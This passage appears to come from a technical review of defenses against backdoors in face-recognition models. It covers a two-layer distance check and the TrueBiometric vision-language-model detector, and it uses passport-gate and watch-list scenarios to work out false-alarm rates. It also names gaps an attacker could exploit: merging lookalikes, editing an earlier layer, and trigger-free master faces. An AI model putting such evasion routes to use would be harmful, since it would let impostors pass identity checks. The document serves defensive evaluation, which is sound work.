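3. They fit a bell curve to the same-person distances and another to the different-person distances, separately for each layer.
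4. During use, they compute both distances for every new pair and look up how well each distance fits the two curves for its layer.

If $p_{\text{same}}$ and $p_{\text{diff}}$ are the heights of a layer's two curves at the measured distance, the likelihood ratio for that layer is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{diff}}}{p_{\text{same}}+p_{\text{diff}}}$$

It is close to 0 for two photos that look like the same person and close to 1 for two that look like different people. The check flags the pair if the difference between the layers,

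$$\Delta=\lvert R_{\text{last}}-R_{\text{earlier}}\rvert,$$

reaches a threshold $\gamma$.

Suppose same-person distances average 0.3 at both layers, while different-person distances average 0.7 at the earlier layer and 1.0 at the last. All four curves have a standard deviation of 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, since the paper gives no fitted values. Ben presents Anna's passport to a gate whose model merges their identities. The distance is 0.65 at the earlier layer and 0.35 at the last.

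| Layer | Distance | Fit to "same" | Fit to "different" | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.65 | $e^{-6.125}=0.002$ | $e^{-0.125}=0.882$ | 0.998 |
| Last | 0.35 | $e^{-0.125}=0.882$ | $e^{-21.125}\approx 0$ | 0.000 |

The table leaves out a constant factor that cancels in the ratio. The difference $\Delta$ is 0.998, so the check flags the pair even at a strict threshold of 0.98. If Anna herself arrives and the distances are 0.40 and 0.35, $R$ is 0.018 at the earlier layer and practically 0 at the last, so she passes.

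The operator can fit the curves on the suspect model itself, because one merge hardly affects the other people in the sample. Choosing $\gamma$ takes many more photos than fitting the curves, because at a false-positive rate of 0.0001, 10,000 ordinary pairs would produce only one false alarm on average, too few to set the threshold reliably.

### What the two-layer check caught

Khan and colleagues attacked 2,000 copies of FaceNet, merging one pair of people in half of them and shattering four people in the other half. Recall is the share of attacked photo pairs that the check flagged.

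| False-positive rate | Recall, merging | Recall, shattering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95.6% | 92.0% |
| 0.0001 | 92.5% | Not stated |
| 0.000016 | 88.9% | Not stated |

At the strictest setting tested for shattering, recall was 82.1%. Shattering is harder to detect because it moves a person's photos apart by widely varying amounts. In the illustration above, two photos of Anna might end up 0.65 apart at the last layer. Their cosine is 0.35, too low for a match at FaceNet's example threshold, so the attack has worked. But 0.65 is halfway between the two curves, so $R_{\text{last}}$ is only 0.5 and the check doesn't flag the pair.

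The check became less reliable as the attacker targeted more people, but editing the model heavily also shows up in an ordinary accuracy test. Merging 40 pairs lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 89.8%, while shattering 40 people lowered it by at most about three percentage points. With 57 people shattered, the backdoor began to fail, and the model recognised some of them again.

Khan and colleagues name two limits of this check. First, if the merged people look alike, the earlier layer can't clearly separate them either. In the illustration, an earlier-layer distance of 0.5 would make $\Delta$ only 0.5. Someone choosing a passport to share would probably pick a lookalike, in case an officer glances at the photo. Second, the check relies on an untouched earlier layer, so an attacker who also edits that layer may avoid detection.

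The two-layer check takes less work than training a new last layer, and it reveals which people the attacker targeted. It should also catch the version of Weight Surgery that hides the missing dimension, because it uses distances instead of the rank of the weight matrix.

### Asking chatbots to look for triggers

*From Detection to Correction* (2025) proposes TrueBiometric, a system that looks for the trigger itself. It sends each photo to five commercial vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, and instructs them to look for stickers, patches, unnatural makeup, digitally inserted accessories and grainy noise. If at least three report something suspicious, the system treats the photo as poisoned.

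The researchers tested this on 100 pictures from each of three collections. Two of the collections show faces. The third, CIFAR-10, contains tiny pictures of objects, and the researchers used those of birds and aeroplanes.

| Collection | Poisoned pictures flagged | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig (celebrities) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 |
| LFW | 17 of 17 | 1 of 83 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 90 |

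The paper's claim to detect poisoned images with 100% accuracy is based on these 37 pictures, 27 of which show faces. A detector that misses one poisoned face in ten would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 27. The instructions also list the same kinds of trigger that the researchers had planted, such as makeup and patches.

The vote did not clearly help. Used by itself, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either face collection. On PubFig, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 43 of the 90 clean photos, Gemini 2.5 Pro 35 and Grok-3 12. The majority vote wrongly flagged five photos, all of which these three models had flagged. The five models were current in 2025, so newer ones could give quite different results.

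### Why the noise step does not suit a passport gate

TrueBiometric does not reject a flagged photo. It tries to neutralise the trigger with noise calculated for that photo. With $x$ for the photo, $y$ for the person's true name, $f$ for a classifier and $\alpha$ for a small step size, it repeats

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Each of the 200 steps changes the pixels slightly to move the classifier's answer toward $y$, with a limit on the total change. On average, the largest change to any pixel was 22% of the full brightness range on PubFig and 33% on LFW. Afterwards the classifier gave the right name for every poisoned picture.

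This result is weak evidence that the trigger is gone. Adding noise of this kind is a standard way to make a classifier give almost any chosen answer, and the researchers chose the correct one. They also computed the noise with a classifier trained only on clean data, although the defender in their threat model has no verified clean data.

Correctly labeled training data includes the true name, but at a passport gate the system is supposed to determine it. The system has only the name in the passport, so if Ben presents Anna's passport, "correcting" his photo toward her name would help him get through.

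The tests do not cover open-set verification. The system is meant for identification from a fixed list, and the noise step needs a classifier with an output for each person. The detection step does not, so an operator could run it before any face system and ask people to remove whatever it finds. But sending every photo to five models run by four outside companies would be slow and raise privacy problems, which the researchers partly acknowledge.

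### A thousand false alarms for one attack

Suppose a gate makes a million comparisons and only one involves a merged pair. At a false-positive rate of 0.001, the two-layer check raises about 1,000 false alarms and has a 95.6% chance of catching the real attack. With $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $N$ for the number of comparisons, the chance that any given alarm is real is

$$\frac{r}{r+f(N-1)}\approx\frac{0.956}{0.956+1000}\approx 0.1\%$$

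The table shows this calculation for all three methods. Model pairing and TrueBiometric examine single photos, so their rows use an assumed rate of one attack in a million photos. The pairing figures are averages over the ten backdoored combinations, and the TrueBiometric figures combine the two face collections.

| Method | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
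|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer check, merging | 0.001 | 95.6% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two-layer check, merging | 0.0001 | 92.5% | 100 | 1 in 110 |
| Two-layer check, merging | 0.000016 | 88.9% | 16 | 1 in 19 |
| Model pairing | 0.001 | 41% | 1,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Model pairing | 0.01 | 78% | 10,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| TrueBiometric | 0.035 | 27 of 27 | 35,000 | 1 in 35,000 |

A thousand false alarms per million travellers may be quite acceptable at a gate. If an officer needs a minute to check each flagged traveller against the passport, the alarms add up to about 17 hours of work. The officer would also easily see that Ben is not Anna, unless the two look alike.

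The same rate is far too high for a watch list. The system compares every picture with everyone on the list, so with 1,000 entries, a false-positive rate of 0.001 means one false alarm per picture on average. Even at 0.000016, the system would raise one for about every 60 pictures. This is a serious weakness because a shattered-class backdoor is most useful against a watch list.

Requiring an alarm on two photos of the same traveller can reduce false alarms. If errors on the two photos were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, and the check would still catch 91% of merges. In practice, a false alarm on one photo probably makes one on the other more likely, so the improvement would be smaller.

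### What each check needs and what it misses

| Check | What the operator needs | What it is suited to | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model pairing | A second model, thousands of unlabelled photos, and the embeddings from both models | Triggers that move a face far from its usual place | Weak backdoors, backdoors in a learned comparison head, and photos that both models place near the same victim |
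| Two-layer check | Outputs of an earlier layer, 128 labelled pairs, and many ordinary pairs to set the threshold | Edits to the last layer | Merges of lookalikes, and backdoors that also change the earlier layer |
| TrueBiometric | Five outside AI models, plus a clean classifier and true names for the noise step | Visible stickers, patches and makeup | Any backdoor that a bare face activates |

Guo and colleagues' 2021 master face would escape both model pairing and TrueBiometric, because it needs no accessory and leaves the embeddings unchanged. A variant of the two-layer check might catch it by flagging pairs that the learned head classifies as a match but whose embeddings have a cosine typical of two different people.

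If a dishonest supplier trains a merge into the whole network, the operator can't check the last layer against earlier, unaltered ones. The operator would then need a second, independently trained model, preferably one that makes its own comparison with the passport photo.
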